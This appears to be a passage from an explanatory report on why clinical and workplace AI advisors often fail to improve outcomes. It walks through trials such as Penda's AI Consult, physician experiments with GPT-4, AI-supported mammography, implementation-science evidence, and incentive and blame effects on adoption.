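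The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians judged these cases without knowing which group the patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

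After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the best estimate is that AI Consult lowered the odds of failure by 23% (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

The raw rates are slightly worse for AI but the adjusted ratio is better because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic accounted for 2% and 13%. If the AI group saw a larger share of its patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers.

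| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with difficult cases | 12 of 300 (4%) | 18 of 600 (3%) |
| Clinic with easy cases | 7 of 700 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) |

In this example, AI prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic, but the AI group still has more failures overall because it has twice as many patients at the difficult clinic. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients at the same clinic. In the trial itself, the estimates favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average. The adjusted ratio is still the better guide to the tool's effect, but it is also consistent with no effect.

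### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, or about 92% in total. It rated the advice as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases and was neutral about the other 40.

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of their decisions about the advice to be unjustified. That percentage is out of all 1,000 decisions, including those to follow the advice.

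Counting only refusals would miss most of the unjustified decisions, because there were 716 unjustified decisions and only 232 refusals. Even if the panel judged every refusal and every case of full compliance unjustified, at least 289 of the 573 decisions to follow the advice partly must also have been unjustified. The true number is probably higher, since most of the advice was good and following it fully would usually be right. An officer might follow the advice partly by adding the missing diagnosis to the notes but not ordering the test that the alert also recommended.

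The panel worked from written records, so some of these decisions may have had good reasons that nobody wrote down. A patient may have refused a test or been unable to pay for it. But such reasons seem unlikely to explain most of the 716.

### Why patients did no better

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect for software that only gives advice. Officers acted on about 48% of the advice in the red alerts, if partly followed advice counts as half. If following all of AI Consult's advice would prevent half of all failures, this level of uptake would prevent about a quarter, lowering the rate from 2.0% to 1.5%. Detecting that reliably would take more than four times as many patients. The trial's result is consistent with a real benefit of this size.

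Penda's officers may also have had less reason to act on the alerts than during the rollout, because the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The control group may have performed unusually well. All Penda officers could use the first version in 2024, and some in the control group may have used the second version until days before the trial. If they remembered what they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would be smaller.

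Most patients recover whatever the officer does. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, as saying that many conditions in primary care get better by themselves. About 98% of patients in the control group had no treatment failure, so on this measure the tool could have helped at most about 2 in 100. Deaths and hospital admissions matter more but were even rarer, affecting 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group. A trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these outcomes.

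Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect that she says she would have missed without AI Consult. If she had sent the infant home, the child might have seemed fine for 14 days, and a trial like this one could have counted the visit as a success.

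Much of the advice may not have mattered. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated each patient, then rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

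After getting the advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans lacking a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, while the number of unhelpful tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. Of the 27 extra anemia tests that the health workers added after the feedback, only one came back positive.

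Measured against the physician's own plan, 53% of the model's recommendations would have brought the health worker's plan closer and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. Low uptake was not the main problem, because following every recommendation would have led them to make more wrong changes as well as more right ones.

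The Nigerian study also casts doubt on ratings based on notes. When academic physicians read the records of 59 of these patients, the share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. When physicians who had met the same patients rated the plans, the share fell by only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The academics gave more credit for treating high blood pressure, and with their extra training they may have been right. But the clinic physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take the pills.

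Penda's results were similar. Reviewers rated the AI group's notes clearly higher, including its diagnoses and treatment plans, but the specific decisions that the researchers counted changed little. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the control group. Officers with AI Consult diagnosed no more new cases of high blood pressure than those without it. But antibiotics cost 15 cents less per patient in the AI group, which more than covered the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

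The Nigerian result may not apply to Penda. The Nigerian health workers had less training than Penda's officers, and they knew their plans would not affect anyone's treatment. Penda had also spent a year adapting its tool. The Penda trial's size and the partial use of the alerts are enough to explain why it found no clear benefit, but a larger trial with better uptake might not find one either.

### Doctors who consult a language model

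Better-trained doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual references, and the rest had only the references. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the median score was 76% for physicians who could use it and 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

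All the physicians in the GPT-4 group whose transcripts survived had consulted it, so the benefit was lost after they consulted it. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not test these explanations. GPT-4 also had an advantage when it worked alone, because the researchers had carefully refined its instructions.

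In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) changed how doctors received the advice. Seventy physicians worked on the same kind of cases with a customized version of GPT-4, pasting in the whole case so they didn't have to know what to ask. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other group wrote down their own answers, then saw the AI's opinion and a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed. Average scores were 85% for the group that saw the AI's opinion first and 82% for the other group, whose initial answers had averaged 75%. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly better than either group.

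No group revised its answers without AI, so part of the second group's gain may have come from looking at the case again. The results also don't show how much the physicians judged the advice and how much they copied it, since copying a good advisor would produce good scores. Finding out would require giving them deliberately flawed advice.

Other experiments suggest that results depend on the task and the form of the advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on managing patients' care rather than diagnosing them. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians reading radiology cases did better overall with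 advice, but those given the model's standard answer or a list of possible diagnoses did not clearly improve.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reported much larger gains with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After 42 orthopedic doctors saw the model's suggestions, accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The doctors were diagnosing the same 40 cases a second time, which may have raised their accuracy a little. Rare diseases are also a favorable test for AI advice, because a doctor who has never seen a condition may recognize it once the model suggests it.

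### AI built into breast cancer screening

In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, AI advised radiologists and also determined how many of them would read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them to check.

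Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The software had already sorted the scans, so nobody had to persuade radiologists case by case that a second reading was unnecessary. They still decided what each scan showed and could dismiss the software's marks.

Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, with no meaningful difference in false alarms. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not catch and doctors diagnose before the next screening is due. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. This 12% reduction could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher.

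Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the additional cancers would probably have appeared more than two years later, and finding those early could save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those would not help the patient. The share of cancers caught at screening rises in either case, so it doesn't show how much patients benefited. Measuring that will require longer follow-up, including of deaths from breast cancer.

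The saving in radiologists' time is more certain, and it is the result that depended least on whether individual doctors accepted the AI's advice. The trial tested the AI's sorting and marks together, so it is harder to tell how much each contributed to the extra detection. The radiologists were fairly experienced, and less experienced ones might miss more when they read a scan alone.

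## How proven practices come into use, and how slowly

After a trial shows that an AI advisor works in the clinics that tested it, other clinics still have to adopt it and keep using it without a research team's help, and many never do. *Implementation science* is the study of how proven practices come into routine use. Its central concern is the gap between the care that research supports and the care that patients get. In 1981, for example, a large trial showed that early treatment of eye disease helps people with diabetes. The American Diabetes Association published eye care guidelines in 1988. *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000) reports that only 38% of patients were getting the yearly eye exam by 1997.

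### Where the figure of 17 years comes from

The same paper is the source of the often-repeated claim that research takes 17 years to reach practice. Balas and Boren took nine procedures, including flu vaccination and mammography, and divided the share of patients getting each one by the number of years since its main trial. Use had grown by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a procedure takes 15.6 years to reach half of the patients who should get it. Earlier studies suggested that findings take at least 6.3 years to get into reviews and textbooks, which left 9.3 years to get from there to patients. The 17 years also include the time from submitting a paper to its publication.

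The nine practices behind this average spread at very different speeds. At the rates observed, cholesterol screening would have reached half of patients in less than nine years, but clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks would have taken 45. Averaging the time each practice would have taken, instead of the speeds, gives about 20 years. The calculation also assumes that use grows in a straight line from zero, whereas new practices often spread slowly at first and then faster.

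*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found that few measured the same thing. Only Balas and Boren followed research all the way into practice. Two other papers also arrived at 17 years, but one traced the citations behind advances in newborn care, and the other gave 17 years as the upper limit for bringing a drug to market.

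Morris and colleagues also noticed that a study behind the 6.3 years gave a range of 6 to 13. Using the whole range, they put the total at 17 to 23 years. The upper figure may be too high, because Balas and Boren calculated their last step by subtraction. If findings took longer to reach textbooks, the step from textbooks to patients would be shorter and the total would stay the same.

Later estimates are similar. *So what?* reports that Khan and colleagues followed five practices in cancer prevention and screening and found an average delay of 15 years, with 13 for doctors' advice to quit smoking and 21 for mammography. The original 17-year figure has meanwhile become a slogan. In *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) looked at 135 recent articles that cite Balas and Boren and found that 77 cited them for that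 figure. *Optimizing Cancer Care Delivery through Implementation Science* repeats another version, that 17 years pass before 14% of research reaches practice, which is a very different claim from half of patients getting a procedure.

Nobody knows what the right delay would be. Quick adoption can do harm too. Morris and colleagues point out that doctors widely gave the drug lidocaine to heart attack patients for 25 years without evidence that it worked. The delay can also shrink. In June 2020, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discussed how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years, and the first ones arrived before the end of that year. The historical average is therefore a weak basis for forecasting how quickly AI advisors will spread. But if adoption did take 15 years, most clinics would never use the version of an AI advisor that researchers had tested, because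 developers would have long since replaced it.

### Two frameworks applied to one advisor

HealthTracker is software that advises Australian family doctors on preventing heart disease. It estimates a patient's risk from the medical record, applies ten sets of guidelines and recommends tests, drugs or lifestyle changes. Human experts wrote its rules, so it is a simple kind of AI advisor. *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* (Abimbola, Patel and colleagues, 2019) describes its history. In a randomized trial at 60 practices and Aboriginal health services, HealthTracker raised by about 10 percentage points the share of eligible patients whose risk factors had been properly measured, but it did not clearly raise the share of high-risk patients with the recommended prescriptions. Researchers then followed 41 of the sites under everyday conditions.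 Prescribing improved for high-risk patients who had been undertreated, but use of the software was patchy.

Researchers often explain such results with the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, a list of factors that may help or hinder a new practice. Its developers combined 19 earlier theories, according to *Implementation science in nutrition practice*. The original list had 39 factors in five domains: the innovation itself, the inner setting (such as a clinic), the outer setting (such as the health system around it), the individuals involved and the process of introducing the innovation.

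*Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) presents a seven-domain framework for explaining why people reject or abandon a technology and why it fails to spread or last. The table sorts the factors that affected HealthTracker using both frameworks.

| Influence on HealthTracker | Consolidated Framework | Greenhalgh's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Heart risk differs between populations | No separate domain | Condition |
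| The software is an add-on that draws on the clinic's own records | Innovation | Technology |
| Benefits, financial and other, go to different groups | Innovation | Value |
| Doctors have their own experiences and concerns | Individuals | Adopters |
| Practices differ in leadership, mission and collaboration | Inner setting | Organization |
| Government policy creates incentives | Outer setting | Wider system |
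| Sites had help with installing and using the software | Process | No separate domain |
| All of these interact and change over time | No separate domain | Adaptation over time |

The frameworks overlap a good deal, but Greenhalgh's also predicts how hard a program will be to establish. It rates each domain as simple, complicated (many parts, but predictable) or complex (parts that interact in unpredictable ways). Greenhalgh and colleagues studied six technology programs in British health and social care for up to three years. Complicated programs were hard but not impossible to establish. Programs that were complex in several domains rarely, if ever, became routine. One of the six gave satellite trackers to people with cognitive impairment who tended to wander. Of 11 eligible people, seven agreed to try a tracker and three were still using it later. Each tracker had to suit the person who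 wore it, and relatives, a call center and care staff all had to adjust their work around it.

Abimbola and colleagues found complexity in all seven domains for HealthTracker, so the framework would have predicted trouble. But they already knew that uptake had been patchy, and it is easier to find complexity in a program after it has struggled. A fair test would be to rate programs before launch and compare the predictions with a simple guess. If 80% of such programs fail, always predicting failure will be right 80% of the time, so a framework is useful for forecasting only if it does better. Greenhalgh and colleagues say their framework needs more testing.

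The Consolidated Framework is even less of a forecasting tool. A clinic manager who goes through its list before buying an AI advisor may notice an overlooked problem, such as staff having no time for training. But the list doesn't show which factor will matter most there, or how much addressing it would increase uptake. Better estimates would require many studies that use the same categories, and these are scarce. Peek and colleagues describe a review of 202 studies of decision support, of which only 70 used any framework. Those 70 studies used 50 different frameworks, 40 of them only once.

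### Barriers that recur, inside and outside the software

*Barriers and facilitators to the implementation and adoption* (Böhm-Hustede, Lubasch and colleagues, 2026) combined 30 reviews of what helps or hinders the adoption of clinical decision support. The reviews covered 721 studies and named 101 distinct factors. Usability and usefulness each appeared in 22 of the reviews, training and the organization's readiness in 21, and trust and fit with the normal workflow in 20. The reviews mostly drew on different studies, so these factors don't recur just because the reviews summarized the same evidence.

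Developers routinely test only 12 of the 101 factors when they validate a system, mainly aspects of performance such as accuracy and usability. Another 65 concern how people perceive the system and whether they adopt it, and 24 depend on where it is installed. Some of these other 89 factors may still depend partly on the software. Trust, for example, is among the 65 but may depend partly on accuracy.

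A hospital may lack the digital systems it needs to use an AI advisor, whatever its clinicians think of the technology. Böhm-Hustede and colleagues cite assessments that rate hospitals' digital maturity from 0 to 7, with advanced decision support at stage 6. In 2024, 56% of 1,584 German hospitals were at stage 0 and fewer than 2% were above stage 3. In the United States, about 16% of 1,026 hospitals had reached stage 6 or 7.

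The number of reviews that mention a factor may have little to do with how much that factor lowers uptake. Training, for example, might appear often because it is easy to ask about. One review that Peek and colleagues summarize tried to measure effects, using 48 studies of decision support in primary care. It found that human and organizational factors reduced use, while technological factors had no measurable effect.

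Many barrier studies ask people what they expect to go wrong. Bogner, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, looked only at systems that clinics had actually introduced. They screened 10,875 articles and found 13 that qualified, nine of which named specific barriers or aids. Sorted by the Consolidated Framework, the barriers and aids fell into these domains:

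| Domain | Barriers | Aids |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 5 | 3 |
| Inner setting | 6 | 2 |
| Individuals | 4 | 0 |
| Outer setting | 1 | 1 |
| Process | 0 | 6 |

By this count, 11 of the 16 barriers lay outside the tool itself. They included poor fit with the clinic's workflow, missing equipment, and staff who lacked the skills or motivation to use the system. Half of the factors that helped concerned how the clinic introduced the system, such as by finding out early what clinicians needed. These numbers are small, and the search ended in May 2022, before hospitals had much chance to try language models. Five of the 13 systems did not use machine learning.

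None of the nine studies reported laws or cost as a barrier, although both come up often in discussions of medical AI. Bogner and colleagues suggest that hospitals had probably weighed the cost before they began. A hospital that decided it couldn't afford the system, or whose lawyers advised against it, would not have appeared in a study of systems in use. Studies can also miss barriers because of whom they interview. In a review of 111 studies described by Peek and colleagues, 70% of the findings came from health professionals, 7.5% from managers and 3.4% from regulators and policymakers. The same review found that most influences on older, rule-based systems also apply to AI, with exceptions such as regulation and intellectual property.

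### What raises use

Audit and feedback means measuring how often professionals follow a recommended practice and showing them the result, often next to their colleagues' results, as Penda did with unresolved red alerts. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, covered 292 studies in its latest review of this method, *Audit and feedback* by Ivers and colleagues (2025). The review found that feedback raised the share of patients who got the recommended care by about 6 percentage points on average. That is close to the average gain from decision support, and equal to about two years of progress at the speed Balas and Boren measured. Feedback tends to help more when performance starts low and when the feedback comes with a concrete plan for improving.

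A hospital that ranks its doctors by how often they follow an AI advisor will discourage justified overrides as well as bad ones. It would be safer to base feedback on whether patients got the right care, whatever the advisor had recommended.

Much larger gains are possible when a whole group of hospitals works on one problem. In the early 2000s, more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan tried to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins. Staff followed a short list of precautions, such as washing their hands, covering the patient with sterile drapes and removing catheters that were no longer needed. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost and colleagues, 2006) reported that the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. The study had no comparison group, so infections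 might have fallen somewhat anyway, but a drop of about 80% is hard to explain that way.

Abimbola and colleagues describe a later analysis that attributes the success mainly to the social arrangements around the checklist, though journalists and health officials often credited the checklist itself. Units felt pressure to join because others had, and their staff talked in weekly conference calls. Infection figures made it embarrassing to lag behind, and units were formally accountable for their results. British hospitals had much less success with the same checklist. A hospital that buys an AI advisor because of an impressive trial could be disappointed for the same reason, since the software doesn't include the coaching and attention that came with the trial.

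### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which staff go through aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and that nobody has left a sponge inside. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports a test of the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and the share with major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

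Many health systems then made the checklist compulsory. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared about 216,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced the checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate hardly changed.

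One explanation is that many Ontario hospitals used the checklist only in name. Hospitals reported using it in well over 90% of operations, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still scrubbing in and nobody is listening. The gap between official and actual use can be very large. Greenhalgh and colleagues cite a Norwegian audit that found 75% of hospitals had adopted remote consultations in principle, but fewer than 1% of outpatient appointments in the participating specialties were remote.

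This explanation requires a lot of box-ticking. For a rough calculation, suppose that proper use of the checklist cuts deaths by 47%, as in the eight hospitals. Ontario's best estimate was a fall of about 9%, which would mean that staff began using the checklist properly in only about a fifth of operations. Even a fall of 20%, the largest compatible with the data, would imply proper use in only about 43%.

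The other explanation is that the 2009 estimate of the benefit was too high. The study compared each hospital with its own past and had no control hospitals. It also recorded few deaths, roughly 56 before and 32 after. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, which are the most like Ontario's, the fall in the death rate from 0.9% to 0.6% could have been due to chance.

The study's data on patient care also make such a large effect hard to believe. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time, and the share of patients who got all six rose from 34% to 57%. If the whole benefit went to those additional 23 patients in every 100, their risk of death would have had to fall by about 3 percentage points, which is twice the average patient's total risk before the checklist was introduced. The checklist may have helped in ways that the six steps don't capture,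 such as by improving teamwork, but those other benefits would have to account for much of the effect.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The 2009 study very likely overstated the benefit, and some Ontario staff surely ticked the boxes without doing the checks properly. Three months may also have been too short for habits to change. The Ontario result doesn't show that the checklist is useless, because even a 9% fall in deaths would be a large benefit from a one-page checklist.

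Observers in the operating rooms could have recorded how staff actually used the checklist, and introducing it at randomly chosen hospitals first would have provided a fair comparison. A hospital that makes an AI advisor compulsory needs similar evidence. Its software can record that a doctor acknowledged every alert, but the record looks the same whether or not the doctor considered the advice.

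## Why organizations hold back: incentives, blame and routine

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a sample of American businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 24.6% had done so in the period that ended on October 4, 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025.

Large businesses use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of the Census Bureau's survey and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. Counting workers instead of firms therefore gives a higher figure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter, and that those firms had 32% of all employees. The wording of the question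 also affects the figure. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 12% of the largest businesses said yes. By February, with the broader question, about 30% did.

Businesses seem to be adopting AI about as fast as they intend to. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and slightly more than that were using it by October. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes a similar match in the first half of 2025. The totals could match even if the firms that adopted AI were not the ones that had planned to, but most businesses without AI apparently have no plans to start using it.

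Payment records suggest wider adoption. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. But Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that the figure, 55.9%, covers only businesses in the transaction data of Ramp, a payments company whose customers may not be typical.

In a study by Gallup and two other organizations, 28% of American employees said they used AI at least weekly (cited in Chalfant, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, 2026). Frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026).

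### Access, use and acting on advice

These figures measure different steps between a recommendation and its benefit. A payment shows that a company has access to AI, and a yes to the Census question shows that somebody there used it for something, which could be rewriting an email. Neither shows uptake, because staff with full access could use AI heavily for writing and still ignore it whenever it recommended a decision.

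How much time people spend using AI is more informative than whether they use it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, and more than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

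People report gains from AI for themselves more often than for their organizations. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive. Half said it helped them make better decisions, according to ITPro. But only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organization's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier.

Some respondents probably overestimate their own gains. About one in five organizations said the cost of running AI limited how much they used it. Time employees save adds nothing to profit unless the company finds a use for it. Similarly, a better recommendation adds nothing if the organization carries on as before, which it may do even when nobody there doubts it.

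### Routine

Cities often fail to adopt improvements they have tested themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. A typical trial tested a change to a letter or email, such as a simpler notice to people with unpaid traffic fines. On average, 15% of people did what the city wanted without the change, and the change raised that share by 1.9 percentage points.

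When the researchers contacted the departments two to six years after the trials, the cities had adopted only 20 of these 73 changes, or 27%. The changes should have been easy to adopt, because they were cheap, the evidence came from each city's own residents, and city staff had helped to design them. No algorithm was involved, so algorithm aversion cannot explain the low rate.

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 30% of the changes that had a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that seemed to make things worse. They adopted 38% of the changes in the top third by size of effect and 17% of those in the bottom third, but that difference could be due to chance.

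Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending the letter before the trial. Cities that had been sending it adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%). When the trial introduced a new letter, cities kept sending it in only 6 of 52 cases (12%). The gap was 55 percentage points, while academics and behavioral specialists who tried to predict the result expected 11.

Inertia helps a change to an existing routine last, but it works against a new routine. An existing letter already has a budget, a mailing list and somebody whose job is to send it. Once that person has replaced the old text, the city will keep using the new text by default. A new letter won't go out after the trial ends unless somebody arranges the mailing again. The records fit this explanation, because the cities that dropped a new letter had sent nothing in its place.

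The researchers did not randomly choose which trials used an existing letter, so departments that already sent letters might have been better run. But the gap was just as large between trials in the same city. It was also similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so postage doesn't explain it. Some unmeasured difference between the trials may still account for part of it.

If the cities had adopted every effective change, the outcomes they were trying to improve would have risen by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Because of inertia, the actual gain was about 0.9 points.

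AI projects can stall in the same way. Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 specialists at environmental, humanitarian and development organizations for *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*. Individual staff used AI, but this rarely became standard practice across the organization. The reasons included scattered data, a lack of in-house experts, dependence on vendors and inertia. Important uses mostly remained pilot projects.

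An organization can avoid some of this by deciding in advance what it will do when the advice arrives. Ali and colleagues mention a United Nations project in Bangladesh that used forecast-based finance, in which a forecast triggers the release of money under a plan agreed beforehand. In 2020 the project secured $5.2 million two weeks before the monsoon floods peaked and helped more than 220,000 people before the flooding. Nobody had to look for money or argue about whether to trust the forecast while the water was rising. The whole operation cost about half as much per person as the response to the 2019 floods, but the two floods differed, so the saving is only a rough estimate.

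### Incentives

Employees may have a financial reason to reject a good idea. The best test of this comes from Sialkot, a city in Pakistan that makes 30 million soccer balls a year. Workers there use metal dies to cut hexagonal and pentagonal panels from sheets of artificial leather. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes a die the researchers invented that fits the pentagons more tightly together and so wastes less material. It lowered total costs by about 1%, which matters in an industry with profit margins of 8%.

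In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. The die was worth $300 and would have saved the median firm about $413 a month, so that firm would have recovered the price in about three weeks even if it had bought the die. After 15 months, only five of the 35 firms had used it for more than 1,000 balls.

When the researchers asked the other firms why they hadn't adopted the new die, the most common answer was that employees resisted. More than 90% of firms paid their cutters by the piece, and the die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning to use it. A cutter who became 10% slower would earn 10% less, while the owner kept the savings on material. Cutters also knew more about the die than the owners did, and some told them that it didn't work well. One large firm that paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus bought 40 of the dies, though it had received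 nothing from the researchers.

In a second experiment, the researchers reminded all the remaining firms of the die's benefits. At a random half, they also offered one cutter and one printer about a month's pay each ($150 and $120) for showing the owner that they could use the new die. Among firms that had not yet adopted it, 5 of 13 with the offer did so within six months, compared with 0 of 13 without the offer. If the offer had no effect, a gap this large in either direction would occur only about 4% of the time, though 26 firms are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

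The bonus probably made up for some of the cutter's lost earnings and gave the cutter a reason to show the owner what the die could do. Any owner could have paid the same $270 and earned it back in less than a month. Atkin and colleagues suggest that owners either hadn't thought of it or found it too much trouble to change how they paid people.

Many workers could be in the cutters' position with AI advice. In Penda's Kenyan clinics, visits took about a quarter longer with the AI tool. A clinician paid per patient would lose about a fifth of their income if every visit took that much longer. A law firm that bills by the hour could also lose income from advice that ends a case sooner. A manager who asks these workers whether the software is any good would, like the owners in Sialkot, be asking people who would lose income if it were adopted.

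### Blame and image

An employee and an employer can want different decisions even if they agree on how likely the advice is to be right. A bad loan costs a bank the same whether the loan officer followed the software or overruled it, but the two errors may have very different consequences for the officer.

Suppose a loan officer thinks the software's recommendation has an 80% chance of being right. If wrongly following it and wrongly overruling it would hurt the officer equally, following it is the better choice. But suppose wrongly following it would do five times as much damage to the officer's career. The expected damage is then 0.2 × 5 = 1 for following the recommendation and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for overruling it. The officer is safer overruling it, although this raises the bank's chance of a mistake from 20% to 80%.

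Blame can also make people follow advice too often. If the bank investigates bad overrides but forgives anyone who followed the software, wrongly following it might hurt the officer only a fifth as much as wrongly overruling it. The officer would then be better off following a recommendation with only a 20% chance of being right, since the expected harm to the officer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for following and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for overruling.

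Which error people feel worse about depends partly on what their colleagues do. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm. The employee asks either an AI tool or a senior analyst for help with a report, and the client is disappointed with the result. Participants read which of the two the employee's colleagues or boss normally asked, then rated the employee's regret from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

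| Source of help | Others normally ask the AI tool | Others normally ask the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Senior analyst | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The same failure caused more regret when the help had come from AI than when it had come from the analyst. The difference was about 1.1 points where people normally asked the analyst and about 0.6 where they normally asked the AI. Early users therefore face the most regret, and others might not start until AI use is common. It made no clear difference whether colleagues or the boss set the example.

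One explanation is that people can share blame with an analyst but not with software. Some participants who had asked the analyst did say the analyst was at fault. But many also thought the analyst would have given better help, which may be a sensible reason for regret. The experiment measured how people expected to feel about an imaginary failure and did not test whether a boss would punish them for it.

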